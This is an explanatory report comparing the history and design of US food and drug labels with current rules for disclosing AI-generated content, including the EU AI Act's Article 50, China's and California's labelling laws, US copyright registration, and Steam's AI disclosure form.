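# Food and drug labels as a model for disclosing AI-generated content

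## What food and drug labels say, and what AI disclosure rules ask for

The law requires sellers to print labels on food and drugs so that buyers can learn facts about a product that they couldn't see or taste in the shop. In the past few years, governments and scientific journal publishers have written similar rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Under these rules, a software company may have to mark the pictures its program produces, a broadcaster may have to tell viewers that a video is fake, and a researcher may have to declare that a chatbot helped write a paper. Some laws also require developers to describe the data they used to build their systems. Commentators often compare these rules to the panel on a cereal box or the leaflet in a box of pills. The comparison is useful because food and drug labels have produced more than a century of results, good and bad. But "label" covers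 several different things, even on food and medicine.

### Two packages

A box of breakfast cereal in an American supermarket can carry three kinds of label. The *ingredient list* states what went into the product, heaviest first: corn, sugar, malt flavouring, salt. A shopper with a milk allergy may need nothing else. The Nutrition Facts panel is a *content declaration*, a statement of measured amounts in the finished product, such as the calories, fat, sodium and sugar in one serving. Someone with diabetes can use it to count carbohydrates. The front of the box may also carry *process labels*, which state how the product was made. Examples are an organic seal and the word "bioengineered", which means that the cereal contains material from genetically modified crops. Two cereals with identical Nutrition Facts panels can carry different process labels.

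A box of ibuprofen tablets carries some of the same information as a cereal box. The Drug Facts panel on the back begins with a content declaration, which gives the active ingredient and its amount, 200 milligrams in each tablet. It ends with the inactive ingredients, the starch, wax and colouring that make up the rest of the tablet. In between is a part that the cereal box mostly lacks, which lists the drug's uses (relief of minor aches, reduction of fever) and its dangers, including severe stomach bleeding. This is an *effect statement*, which describes what the product did when somebody tested it.

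These statements require different kinds of evidence. A manufacturer can write an ingredient list from its own recipe. A content declaration requires laboratory analysis or a calculation from laboratory tables. An accurate process label requires records from the farm or factory, since the finished food may hold no trace of how it was produced. An effect statement requires an experiment, usually on people, which may reveal effects that a chemist could not have predicted from the drug's formula.

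### How US law came to require them

The first national law, the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, dealt mainly with composition. It banned interstate trade in adulterated and misbranded food and drugs. The ban followed scandals over insanitary meat-packing plants, poisonous preservatives, and cure-all claims for worthless medicines, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*. Under the Act, as reprinted by ProCon, a drug counted as misbranded if its package did not give the quantity of any alcohol, morphine, opium, cocaine, heroin, cannabis or a few other substances in it. The Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States* (2024) explains that sellers needed no approval and could sell any drug with an accurate label.

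Accurate labels were not enough to end the trade in soothing syrups for crying babies. Many of the syrups contained morphine, heroin or opium, and babies became addicted. The 1906 law required only that the maker declare the narcotic and the dose, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Pure Food and Drugs*. Newspapers and the American Medical Association campaigned against the syrups, and druggists pledged to stop selling them over the counter. A federal narcotics law, the Harrison Act of 1914, finally made the trade illegal.

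The law was at first weaker on claims about what a medicine did. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the Act covered false statements about a drug's ingredients or identity, but not false claims that it cured a disease. Congress banned false cure claims the next year, but only where the seller meant to defraud the buyer, which was hard to prove. In 1937 a company sold the drug sulfanilamide dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, and 107 people died, many of them children. According to the FDA, the disaster showed the need for safety checks before sale. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 dropped the requirement to prove intent and made companies show that a new drug was safe before they marketed it. It also made manufacturers list the ingredients of any food for which the government had set no standard recipe.

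In 1962, after the sleeping pill thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe, Congress required companies to prove to the FDA that a drug worked before selling it. This general requirement came fifty-six years after companies first had to state what was in a medicine.

The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 made nutrition labelling mandatory for packaged foods. It also standardised the ingredient panel, serving sizes and terms such as "low fat", and authorised some health claims on food for the first time. The Drug Facts rule, which the FDA (2006) dates to 11 March 1999, similarly standardised the labels of non-prescription medicines, with the same headings in the same order on every box. Process labels, which describe how food is produced, come under the Department of Agriculture, through laws Congress passed on organic food in 1990 and bioengineered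 food in 2016.

### What an AI disclosure can describe

If a magazine illustrates an article about a flood with a picture made by an AI system, the caption may include the words "AI-generated image". This is an *output label*, a notice attached to content that AI generated or altered. The article may end with a note that the reporter did the interviews and wrote the text, and used a chatbot to translate two of the interviews and shorten the draft. This is a *contribution statement*, an account of which tasks AI did in making a work and which tasks people did. Neither gives information about the program itself, such as which company built it, what data it was built from, and how often its translations are wrong. A disclosure about the system would cover those points, and it would be the same for every magazine that used the program.

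In cereal box terms, an output label is a process label, and so is a contribution statement, which gives more detail. A *training data summary*, a developer's published description of the data it trained a model on, most resembles an ingredient list. An effect statement for AI would report how a system performed in tests, but the main disclosure laws do not require one.

Most of these programs are *learned systems*, meaning their behaviour comes from adjusting numerical weights on data, not from rules that a programmer wrote. To build one that writes text, developers start with a network of billions of weights, set at random. A computer takes a passage from a huge collection of web pages, books and code and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. It compares the result with what does come next, then adjusts each weight slightly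 to make the right answer more likely. After trillions of such predictions, the system can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on scores that people or other programs give to its attempts.

At that point they usually freeze the weights and release the system. When a user sends a request, the system calculates probabilities for the first word of a reply, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It does not look anything up in its training data, although it can reproduce passages that occurred there often. Many picture generators work on a related principle. They are trained to remove random noise from millions of images. To make a new picture, they start from pure noise and remove it step by step, guided by the user's description.

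### Who must disclose what

The European Union has the broadest law. Article 50 of its AI Act gives different duties to the *provider*, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it professionally. According to the European Commission, providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. They must also add *machine-readable marks*, such as watermarks or signed metadata, to what their systems generate, so that software can tell that AI made it. Deployers must inform people about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, sound or video, and about texts on matters of public interest that AI wrote and no human reviewed. They must also inform anyone on whom they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. The Act has exceptions, for instance for tools that only help with editing.

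These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but a July amendment gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to begin marking. Its preamble, published on EUR-Lex, says this was to let them adapt "without disrupting the market". The law firm Morgan Lewis stressed in *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) that the delay covered only the provider's marking duty, so a company publishing a deepfake in September already had to label it. The extension has now ended. Under Article 99, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is whichever is lower, and the July amendment extended that concession to somewhat larger firms, called "small mid-caps".

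Some Chinese news reports wrongly put the maximum fine for unlabelled AI content at 7 per cent. The news site 凤凰网, in *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), traced the error to a different rule that took effect on the same day. Since 2 December the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, a harm that an "AI-generated" label would do little to remedy. Breaking that ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover.

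The Commission backs a voluntary Code of Practice on the technical side of marking. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), the code's central requirement is two layers of marking, signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique yet meets all of the Act's requirements. Companies that sign have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detection work with that of others. Signing helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but it is not conclusive proof. The Act covers AI output intended for use in the EU wherever the company is based.

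China's rules took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued that March, require two labels, one that people can see or hear and one in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check uploads for the metadata. The Measures set no fines of their own, and authorities punish violations under other laws.

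California has one law on outputs and another on training data. The California AI Transparency Act, signed in 2024, covers providers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in each file, let users add a visible one, and offer a free tool for checking whether a file came from their system. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The legislature moved the start date from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026, when Article 50 began to apply in Europe. The training data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a summary of the data used to train their generative systems and has no penalty clause of its own. The EU AI Act requires a comparable summary from developers of general-purpose models.

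Since 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has asked authors to describe in the paper how they used AI. It also rules out chatbots as authors because a program cannot take responsibility for the work. Scientific journals cannot fine anyone, but an editor who finds undeclared AI use can reject, correct or retract the paper. Although this enforcement is weak, journals ask for a statement of what AI contributed, which the EU, China and California do not.

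### What has to happen for a disclosure to work

A company could obey every one of these rules and leave the public no better off. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil compared eighteen policies that force organisations to publish facts about themselves, from corporate accounts to nutrition labels, and drew up a five-step "action cycle" to find where such policies failed. First, a government makes a rule about what to disclose. The company then collects the information and reports it. Readers notice the report and understand it, and some of them choose differently as a result. Finally, the company notices the changed choices and alters its product or its conduct.

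*Full Disclosure* uses packaged cookies as an example. Congress wanted nutrition labels to reduce heart disease, cancer and other chronic illness. If shoppers go on choosing cookies by price and taste, the label has no effect. If they switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, or buy "healthier" cookies and eat more of them, the label has changed behaviour without doing what Congress wanted. *Full Disclosure* counts the policy as a success only if shoppers end up with a better diet overall. Researchers who measure only whether people noticed a label or acted on it can therefore miss whether it achieved its purpose.

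Each step can fail. Rules are negotiated, and the quantity they require may not be the one people need. Since 1986 American factories have had to report how many pounds of each toxic chemical they release, but not how poisonous the chemicals are or who breathes them. Reporting fails when nobody checks it. *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, a later chapter by Fung and his co-authors, notes that in the early years of this programme, congressional investigators suggested that more than a third of the factories covered had sent in no report.

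The researchers looked for information that readers value, can understand, and see when they are making a decision. Their favourite example is Los Angeles County, where restaurants must post the result of their latest hygiene inspection in the window as an A, B or C. The grades are familiar from school, and people see them where they choose a place to eat. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C. Their counter-example is the safety data sheet that American employers must post for hazardous chemicals. One study found that workers understood only about 60 percent of the information in these sheets. Even workers who understood all of it might have no practical choice except to find another job.

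Companies sometimes respond to disclosure before readers do. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, cite research on chemical companies that cut their pollution before the public or the press had reacted to the figures. Companies can also improve the published number without fixing the underlying problem, or, like some hospitals, avoid patients who would worsen their record. Their Transparency Policy Project concluded that such policies "more often fail than succeed". In the 2013 article, Weil, Graham and Fung advise governments to look for another tool when no agreed measure exists, when nobody can communicate the risk clearly, or when the agency in charge lacks the capacity to oversee the system. They think a ban may be better for some hazards, such as mercury in food. Agreed measures are also a problem for AI marking. According to 凤凰网, officials were still drafting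 common technical standards for the marks on the day the EU's extension ended.

The flood picture goes through the same steps. Article 50 may require a label on it, and the magazine may or may not attach one. A reader may miss the label, or may think it means that the flood never happened, when only the picture is synthetic. A reader who understands it correctly might turn the page, look for a real photograph elsewhere, or trust the article a little less. The magazine might then pay for photographs, carry on as before, or quietly stop labelling. A cookie label succeeds if it leads to a healthier diet, which doctors can measure. The European Commission describes the purpose of Article 50 as trust and integrity in the information people receive, which is harder to measure. If a reader sees so many AI labels that she stops believing genuine photographs, the labels have influenced her but undermined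 that trust.

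## What triggers a label

A labelling rule needs a test for which products it covers. When the label is about a substance, the test can be a measurement. American companies may label a food "gluten-free" only if it contains less than 20 parts of gluten per million, and an inspector can check the claim by having a laboratory test a sample. When the label is about a process, there may be nothing to measure, so regulators rely on the company's records or look for something in the product that usually goes along with the process. American officials have tried both approaches with food and have run into trouble with judges and nutrition scientists.

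### Sugar from modified beets

The law Congress passed in 2016 defines bioengineered food as food containing genetic material that was modified in a laboratory in a way that conventional breeding could not achieve and that does not occur in nature. The Department of Agriculture published the detailed standard in December 2018, and companies had to comply from January 2022. Most American corn, soybeans and sugar beets are genetically modified, so the definition could have covered much of what supermarkets sell.

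Refining beets into white sugar or corn into oil removes almost all the DNA and protein. Sugar from a modified beet is the same sucrose as sugar from an ordinary one, and a standard test finds no altered genes in either. The department reasoned that a food with no detectable modified genetic material did not contain any. It let companies leave off the label if they had test results or process records showing that refining removed the material. A soda sweetened with syrup from modified corn therefore did not need a label, though a can of modified sweetcorn did.

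The standard also allowed for accidental mixing. Pollen drifts between fields, and farmers, hauliers and mills use the same equipment for different crops, so a little modified grain turns up in ordinary grain. The department allowed up to 5 per cent of each ingredient to be bioengineered without a label, provided that nobody had put it there on purpose. A tortilla maker needs no label if its ordinary corn arrives with 3 per cent modified corn mixed in, but does need one if it adds the same amount deliberately. A laboratory could not tell the two tortillas apart, so an inspector would need the company's paperwork to apply the 5 per cent limit.

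The Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group, sued in 2020 with food retailers and other non-profits. In 2022 a federal judge in California upheld the exemption for refined foods. He found that the department had broken the law by letting companies disclose by QR code or text message, but he left that option in force while officials reconsidered it. In October 2025 a federal appeals court reversed the decision on refined foods, holding that the department had confused what a test can detect with what a food contains.

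The case went back to the lower court, which issued its order on 3 August 2026. As Zimmerman reported in *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling* (2026), products that rely on highly refined corn oil or sugar can no longer be exempt, and companies cannot meet their duty with a QR code alone. The department must rewrite the standard before 2028. The judge refused its request for an extension to 2029.

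Testing a bottle of oil cannot show which corn it came from, so the new standard will probably have to rely on records that follow the crop from the farm. The European Union has relied on such records since it adopted its labelling rules for genetically modified food in 2003. A European company must label oil made from modified soybeans whether or not any altered DNA survives, though accidental presence of up to 0.9 per cent is exempt. This approach covers the whole process, but it depends on every firm in the supply chain keeping honest records.

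### Additives as evidence of processing

"Ultra-processed" is harder to define than "bioengineered" because no single operation makes a food ultra-processed. The term covers foods such as soft drinks, packaged snacks and many breakfast cereals, which manufacturers assemble from industrial ingredients. According to the FDA's *Ultra-Processed Foods*, they make up an estimated 70 per cent of the American food supply and more than 60 per cent of the calories children eat. Researchers have linked them to heart disease, obesity and some cancers, although the agency says it is still largely unknown how they might cause harm.

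The US government had no definition of ultra-processed foods until this month. In July 2025, FDA and USDA's *Ultra-Processed Foods; Request for Information* (2025) invited evidence for a uniform definition, so that researchers and policymakers would use the term for the same foods. In October 2026, more than 100 scientific and medical experts wrote to the White House budget office to press for the definition's release, according to PBS News' *Why experts are pushing RFK Jr. to release a federal definition* (2026). Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published a draft on 2 December 2026 and opened it to public comment for 30 days.

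The draft definition of ultraprocessed food relies on the ingredient list. Zimmerman's *Trump admin releases first federal definition of ultraprocessed foods* (2026) explains that any product with a certified food colour or a nonnutritive sweetener, such as sucralose, counts automatically. Preservatives and additives that change flavour or texture can also put a food in the category, with some exemptions. Officials treat these additives as signs that a food has been through a certain kind of factory.

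There is a good argument for using additives as the trigger. The Global Food Research Program (2025), a group at the University of North Carolina, explains that heavy processing of grains and proteins destroys the colour and taste people expect, so manufacturers use "cosmetic" additives to restore them. A colouring or flavouring is therefore evidence of heavy processing, even if the additive itself is harmless. Anyone, including an inspector, can apply this test by reading the package, without seeing the production line.

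Expert opinion had also been moving toward an ingredient-based definition of ultra-processed food. In May 2026 a panel of 14 specialists in nutrition, food science, policy and law recommended one (UW News, *A better definition of ultra-processed foods*, 2026). The panel's technical report (Healthy Eating Research, 2026) sorts additives by what they do in food, such as keeping oil and water mixed or giving a gel its texture.

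Susan Mayne, who ran the FDA's food centre until 2023, argues in *New Federal Definition of Ultra-processed Foods* (2026) that the draft definition's markers pick out the wrong foods. As she reads the draft, any added thickener makes a product ultra-processed. A yogurt thickened with pectin would therefore qualify, although pectin is a fibre found naturally in citrus fruit and nutritionists generally regard it as good for health. Lecithin occurs naturally in eggs, legumes and red meat. A product with added lecithin would count as ultra-processed but a steak would not, although studies associate red meat with a higher risk of chronic disease.

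The draft excludes foods that meet the FDA's definition of "healthy". Mayne thinks this exclusion is too narrow, because the criteria are so strict that a yogurt with more than 2.5 grams of added sugar fails. Some yogurts and whole-grain breads that would count as ultra-processed are associated with less chronic disease.

Mayne also doubts that the science supports a label on a single package. The studies compare whole diets, and a finding that people who eat mostly ultra-processed food are less healthy does not show that a particular loaf of bread is harmful. This is also a legal problem, because a mandatory "ultra-processed" label would be compelled speech, and the government would need strong evidence to defend it under the First Amendment. The administration has weakened its position by stating that the draft "does not decide" that these foods harm health. Mayne says the FDA has a duty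 to ban an additive if it is unsafe, as it did with partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fats. No country has yet required an "ultra-processed" label. Mayne agrees that people should eat less of these foods overall, and she lists other uses for a definition, such as dietary advice, taxes and government purchasing.

Some critics say that an additive test does not measure processing. Kevin Klatt, a dietitian and nutrition researcher, compared two brands of chickpea pasta in *Paracelsus Weeps* (2026). Both makers remove the hulls, grind the chickpeas and force the paste through a machine, but one also adds pea starch and xanthan gum. Under NOVA, the classification that most researchers use, the plain pasta belongs in the least processed group and the other is ultra-processed, although their nutritional values are similar. Klatt argues that many of NOVA's problems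 carry over to the federal draft.

He also argues that the studies officials cite in favour of an additive test could not measure additives. Many studies of diet and disease use questionnaires that record whether someone ate corn chips, but not whether the chips contained a preservative, so researchers have to guess which category the chips belong in.

The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that wants action on processed food, accepts that the government's draft definition of ultra-processed foods captures many foods typical of unhealthy diets. But in a statement published by Food Safety News as *Consumer group questions government's proposed definition of ultra-processed foods* (2026), the group objects that the draft counts every chemical preservative, including those that keep food safe. It also misses titanium dioxide, a white colouring that the EU has banned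 from food on safety grounds, because the draft covers "certified" colours and titanium dioxide is only "approved".

California, by contrast, defines a food as ultra-processed only if it contains an additive with a listed function and also either is high in saturated fat, sodium or added sugar, or contains a nonnutritive sweetener or similar substance, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. A gum in a pasta is not enough by itself. DairyReporter's *FDA's UPF definition may lack legal force, but not policy impact* (2026) noted in August that the FDA had submitted its draft definition as a white paper, which is not binding and does not override state rules. In *Identifying ultra-processed foods for policy*, Moran, Khandpur and Roberto (2026) propose defining the foods that are *not* ultra-processed instead. They expect manufacturers to replace any listed additive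 with a similar one that is not on the list.

The draft is better suited to studies of diets, where misclassifying an occasional yogurt matters little, than to mandatory labels on individual products, which need a test that classifies each one correctly.

### What Article 50 covers

Processed food can be identified by its additives, but an AI-generated paragraph may contain no trace of how it was made. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act therefore requires AI providers to add a machine-readable mark. Lawmakers still had to decide which outputs need it.

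The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, contain the fullest account of what triggers a label under the AI Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. They interpret the provider's marking duty broadly, to include content that mixes human and AI material. There is no equivalent of the 5 per cent allowance for modified corn.

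The guidelines exclude several kinds of output. Source code needs no mark, even when it includes comments in ordinary English. Neither do messages that pass only between machines, or very short outputs such as single words, image captions and the text descriptions that blind readers use. A film or games studio that uses AI at several stages of production has to mark only the final result. The Commission reasons that the duty exists to protect people from deception, so content that nobody will read or watch as a message does not need a mark.

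Two further exceptions depend on how much the AI changed. One covers tools that help with "standard editing", and the other covers systems that do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Correcting spelling and grammar, transcribing a conversation, colouring a black-and-white photograph and cleaning noise from a recording are all exempt. A provider must mark a summary, a rewritten passage with a different style and meaning, a face swap, or a photograph whose meaning changes because the AI removed a person.

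Translation is also exempt, even though an AI translator chooses every word on the page. An AI summary needs a mark, although it may reuse many of the author's own sentences. The Commission considers whether the meaning has changed, and the amount of work the machine did hardly matters. That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent deception and the translation is accurate. It is less helpful to a reader who wants to know whether a person or a program translated a witness's words, since a mistranslated "might" can change a story.

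The line between minor and substantial changes is also hard for providers to apply. The Commission calls for judging case by case whether a change is substantial, but providers have to build the mark into software that handles millions of requests. A chatbot asked to "tidy up this paragraph" may add two commas or write a new paragraph, and only the new paragraph requires a mark. A cautious company might mark everything, and a newspaper or platform would then learn very little from the mark.

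The visible label, which the deployer must provide, has a narrower trigger. It applies to deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A realistic AI-generated video of a politician accepting a bribe would qualify, but a cartoon of the same scene would not. Artists and satirists also have to disclose deepfakes, though under lighter rules meant to avoid spoiling the work.

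Human-reviewed text on matters of public interest is exempt from labelling only if a person or organisation also takes editorial responsibility for it. Deepfakes have no such exemption. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written report without a visible label once an editor has checked it, but a fake photograph needs a label even after a check.

The rule also depends on who is using the AI. The guidelines treat a media company, not the journalists working under its instructions, as the deployer. A company that commissions an advertisement but has no say in whether the agency uses AI is not a deployer. Neither is a website that only hosts other people's content, though the Commission encourages such sites to preserve the marks. Someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal reasons has no duty as a deployer to label it, but a political consultant who posts the same video may have to.

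The notice that a chatbot is a machine has a different trigger, which depends on the audience. The provider can leave it out only where the fact is obvious. The Commission would accept that only where there is "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the audience. A coding assistant available only to professional programmers doesn't need the notice, but the maker of a robotic pet that looks and behaves like a real animal has to tell people what it is.

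### Copyright forms and video games

The US Copyright Office asks about AI for a different reason. American copyright protects only what a human created, so the Office needs to know which parts of a work a claimant can own. Its March 2023 guidance requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material that is more than *de minimis* (the legal term for too small to matter) and exclude it from their claim. In a webinar that June, Office staff said that applicants must disclose AI material if it would have been creative enough for copyright by itself had a person made it.

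This test depends on whether a person could hold copyright in the work, not on whether the work deceives, so it divides the same tasks differently. Fixing spelling is *de minimis* because nobody could own a corrected typo. Transcribing a speech word for word is probably *de minimis* too. But a human translator can hold copyright in a translation, so a long AI translation needs disclosing, although Article 50 exempts it. Programmers also routinely own source code, which Article 50 exempts too.

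The comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* shows how the rule works. Its author, Kris Kashtanova, registered it in 2022 without mentioning that the image generator Midjourney had made the pictures. The Copyright Office learned about this from posts on social media. In February 2023 it replaced the registration with a narrower one, which covered Kashtanova's text and the selection and arrangement of words and pictures, but not the pictures themselves. Readers of a comic never see its registration, and the Office had to rely on what the author chose to reveal.

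Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, uses another test. Its owner, Valve, began requiring developers to fill in an AI disclosure section about two years before the current version of the form, according to PCGamesN. The earlier wording, as a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News quoted it in 2024, covered any content made with the help of AI tools during development, including code.

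Valve rewrote its rules for disclosing generative AI on Steam in January 2026. By then AI assistants were part of ordinary programming software, and a rule that covered every use would soon have applied to almost every game. Hitmarker's *Valve has relaxed its rules for disclosing generative AI use* quotes the new text, which focuses on AI used in "creating content that ships with your game and is consumed by players". Valve says efficiency gains from AI-powered tools are not its concern here. Developers still have to declare art, sound and writing made with AI. 80 Level's *Steam has clarified its rules on the use of AI* notes that the list also includes marketing materials and localization (translating a game and adapting it for other countries).

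Valve puts AI that runs during play in a separate category. According to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*, developers who use it must also describe the guardrails that stop it from producing illegal content. When a chatbot writes a character's lines as the game runs, the developer can't check them beforehand.

Valve and the Commission both let AI-generated code go undeclared, but only Valve requires disclosure of AI translation. Valve's rule covers AI work that players encounter, which includes a translated script.

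### One news article under each rule

Suppose a regional newspaper in France covers a flood. A reporter interviews eight people, two of them in Arabic. An AI system transcribes the recordings and translates the Arabic quotes into French. It then writes a draft from the transcripts, and an editor checks the draft against the recordings and revises it. An image generator makes a realistic picture of the town's main street under water. The newspaper also wants to register the article with the US Copyright Office, and a games company wants to reprint it inside a game on Steam.

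| What the AI did | EU hidden mark, from the provider | EU visible label, from the newspaper | US copyright application | Steam form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribed the interviews | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Translated the quotes | No | No | Only if the passages are long or creative enough | Yes |
| Wrote the draft that the editor revised | Yes | No, because an editor reviewed it and the newspaper takes responsibility | Yes, apart from the editor's own creative changes | Yes |
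| Made the flood picture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The picture is the only item that every rule covers. It resembles a real place and looks authentic, so it fits the Act's definition of a deepfake. If the newspaper had asked for a watercolour sketch, the provider would still have to mark the file, but the picture would not need a visible label. An invented street that doesn't resemble any particular place would be a harder case, because the definition refers to existing places and events.

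The rules diverge most on the draft. The AI company has to mark the text it produces, but the newspaper does not have to tell its readers anything. On the copyright form, the newspaper must exclude the AI's sentences and can claim only what the editor added and any creative choices in how people selected and arranged the material. The editor's work makes no difference under Steam's rules, because players would still be reading text that AI helped to create. The transcription triggers few if any of the rules, although an error there could attribute to a witness something she never said.

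A rule modelled on Europe's treatment of genetically modified soybeans would label a whole article if AI was used at any stage of making it. The rule would be easy to state, but it would give the same label to an article that AI wrote and one for which AI only transcribed the interviews.

Under Article 50, the French newspaper would have to label the picture but not the text. The text would also need a label if the editor had published the draft without reading it, but not if the editor had read it and changed nothing, even though the published article would be word for word the same.

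## What the label says: standard units and statements of AI contribution

People can compare two labels only if both companies measured the same thing, used the same units and printed the result in the same place. American officials have spent decades settling these details for food, but they are mostly unsettled for AI. The obvious thing to measure is the share of a work that AI did, and there is no agreed unit for that.

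### Why two cereal boxes are comparable

Companies print nutrients per serving, so shoppers can easily compare two products only if their servings are about the same size. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022), which collects the rules of US agencies, defines a serving as the amount that people aged four or over customarily eat on one occasion. The label gives it in a household measure, such as a cup or a slice, with the weight in brackets. The FDA's *Food Labeling; Serving Sizes* (1993) set reference amounts for 139 categories of food, and each company converts the amount for its category into cups, pieces or slices.

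Suppose the reference amount for a type of cookie is 30 grams. A company whose cookies weigh 11 grams each must list a serving of three cookies, or 33 grams, because that is the whole number of cookies closest to the reference amount. If a rival's cookies weigh 25 grams each, its serving is one cookie. The two panels describe slightly different amounts, so a shopper comparing them has to check the grams. A whole package also counts as one serving if it is sold on its own and holds less than twice the reference amount. Companies can game these cut-offs to some extent, but without them each company could choose its own serving.

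The *percent Daily Value* helps a reader judge whether an amount is large. The Daily Value is a reference amount for one day, and the formula is:

Percent Daily Value = (amount in one serving ÷ Daily Value) × 100

According to the eCFR, the government's regularly updated online edition of the same rules, the Daily Value for sodium is 2,300 milligrams. A cereal with 190 milligrams per serving provides 8.3% of that (190 ÷ 2,300 × 100), which the company prints as 8%. If the cereal also has 3 grams of saturated fat, it provides 15% of the 20-gram Daily Value. A shopper who saw only "190 mg" and "3 g" might have worried about the sodium instead of the saturated fat. Shoppers still have to know that a high percentage is usually good for fibre and bad for sodium. The percentage also depends on the group for which officials set the Daily Value. On a cereal made for toddlers, whose Daily Value for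 sodium is 1,500 milligrams, the same 190 milligrams comes to 13%.

Rounding rules keep companies from printing overly precise numbers, since batches of the same cereal vary. The FDA (2008) tells companies to round calories to the nearest 5 up to 50 calories and to the nearest 10 above that. Sodium above 140 milligrams is rounded to the nearest 10 milligrams. "0 g" of fat on a package means less than half a gram.

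The rounding rules sometimes conflict with the accuracy rules. A company must print 0.70 grams of saturated fat as 0.5 grams, but regulators allow the real amount to exceed the printed one by only 20 per cent, and 0.70 is 40 per cent more than 0.5. The FDA used this example in draft guidance, according to *Declaring Small Amounts of Nutrients and Dietary Ingredients on Nutrition Labels*, by the law firm OFW Law.

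The ingredient list needs no units. Its order shows that a cereal contains more sugar than salt, but companies need not print the amount of either. If an ingredient has ingredients of its own, as chocolate chips do, the company can list them in brackets after its name or merge them into the main list. A company that switches between oils may write that a cracker contains "one or more of" several, if oil is not the main ingredient. This makes the label less informative but keeps it true from one batch to the next.

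Every Nutrition Facts panel has the same headings in the same order, so a regular shopper can find the sodium without reading the rest. On a standard panel, the rules require the number of calories to be at least 22 points high, and companies may not put extra lines in bold to draw attention to them.

### How much of an article did AI write?

An AI label built this way might have a line for "AI share", given as a percentage. Suppose the French newspaper wanted to fill in that line for its 1,000-word flood article. AI drafted 900 of the words, and the reporter wrote the other 100. The editor then rewrote 300 of the AI-drafted words.

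The newspaper could count the words that AI drafted, or only those that survived editing. It could also count tasks. The article took seven: choosing the subject, interviewing, transcribing, translating, drafting, checking facts and editing. AI did the transcribing, the translating and nearly all the drafting. Or the newspaper could count decisions. Suppose ten decisions shaped the article, from whom to interview to what the headline should be, and AI made two of them, choosing which quotations to use and how to order them.

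| What the newspaper counts | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Words drafted | 900 ÷ 1,000 | 90% |
| Words surviving | (900 − 300) ÷ 1,000 | 60% |
| Tasks | 3 ÷ 7 | 43% |
| Decisions | 2 ÷ 10 | 20% |

All four calculations are correct, but each depends on how the newspaper counts. If the editor changed two words in a fifteen-word sentence, the newspaper could count two rewritten words or fifteen. If it treats transcribing and translating as a single task, "preparing the interviews", the task share falls to two in six, or 33%. If the editor reviewed and agreed with the AI's choice of quotations, she might reasonably call those decisions her own, which would reduce the last figure to zero.

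A regulator could settle how to measure "AI share" by picking one method. Serving sizes are also a convention, and they work because the FDA set them for everybody. The regulator could define AI share as the percentage of words in the published text that AI wrote, and a newspaper that always counted that way could at least track its own use of AI over time.

Even so, the number would lack two things that make the sodium figure useful. The first is independent verification. A laboratory can measure the sodium in a finished cereal without the company's help, but nobody can work out how many AI words survived in an article without seeing the drafts. The second is a Daily Value. Scientists know enough about salt and blood pressure to recommend a limit, but there is no comparable evidence that an article that is 60% AI is worse than one that is 30% AI. If the AI made up a twelve-word quotation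 and the editor missed it, the quotation could ruin the article while accounting for only 1.2% of it.

### Two letters and an optional word

The European Commission has not required companies to publish a percentage. Its voluntary code for Article 50, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), allows a company's detection tool to report what proportion of a file AI generated or altered. For the visible label, which publishers put on deepfakes and unreviewed public-interest text, the Code requires only the capital letters "AI" as the main element, though national language laws can call for a translated version.

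The first draft of the Code, from December 2025, would have made publishers classify content as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted". According to Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI Generated Content*, "AI-assisted" included using AI to rewrite or summarise a person's text, remove an object from a picture or make someone look younger with a beauty filter. Faegre Drinker noted that it also covered small colour changes if they altered something meaningful, such as skin tone. The same term would have applied to a filtered portrait and an AI summary of a government report. The final Code dropped the compulsory classification, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

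The distinction remains in a free, optional set of icons for publishers. One reads "AI" alone, one adds "generated" and one adds "modified". In the Commission's user tests, people noticed all the designs, but those with an added word were clearer. The Code nevertheless leaves the extra word optional. PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) reports an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird that gives copyright as one possible reason. "Generated" may imply that the work had no human author and therefore no copyright, so requiring publishers to choose between the two words could have reduced their protection.

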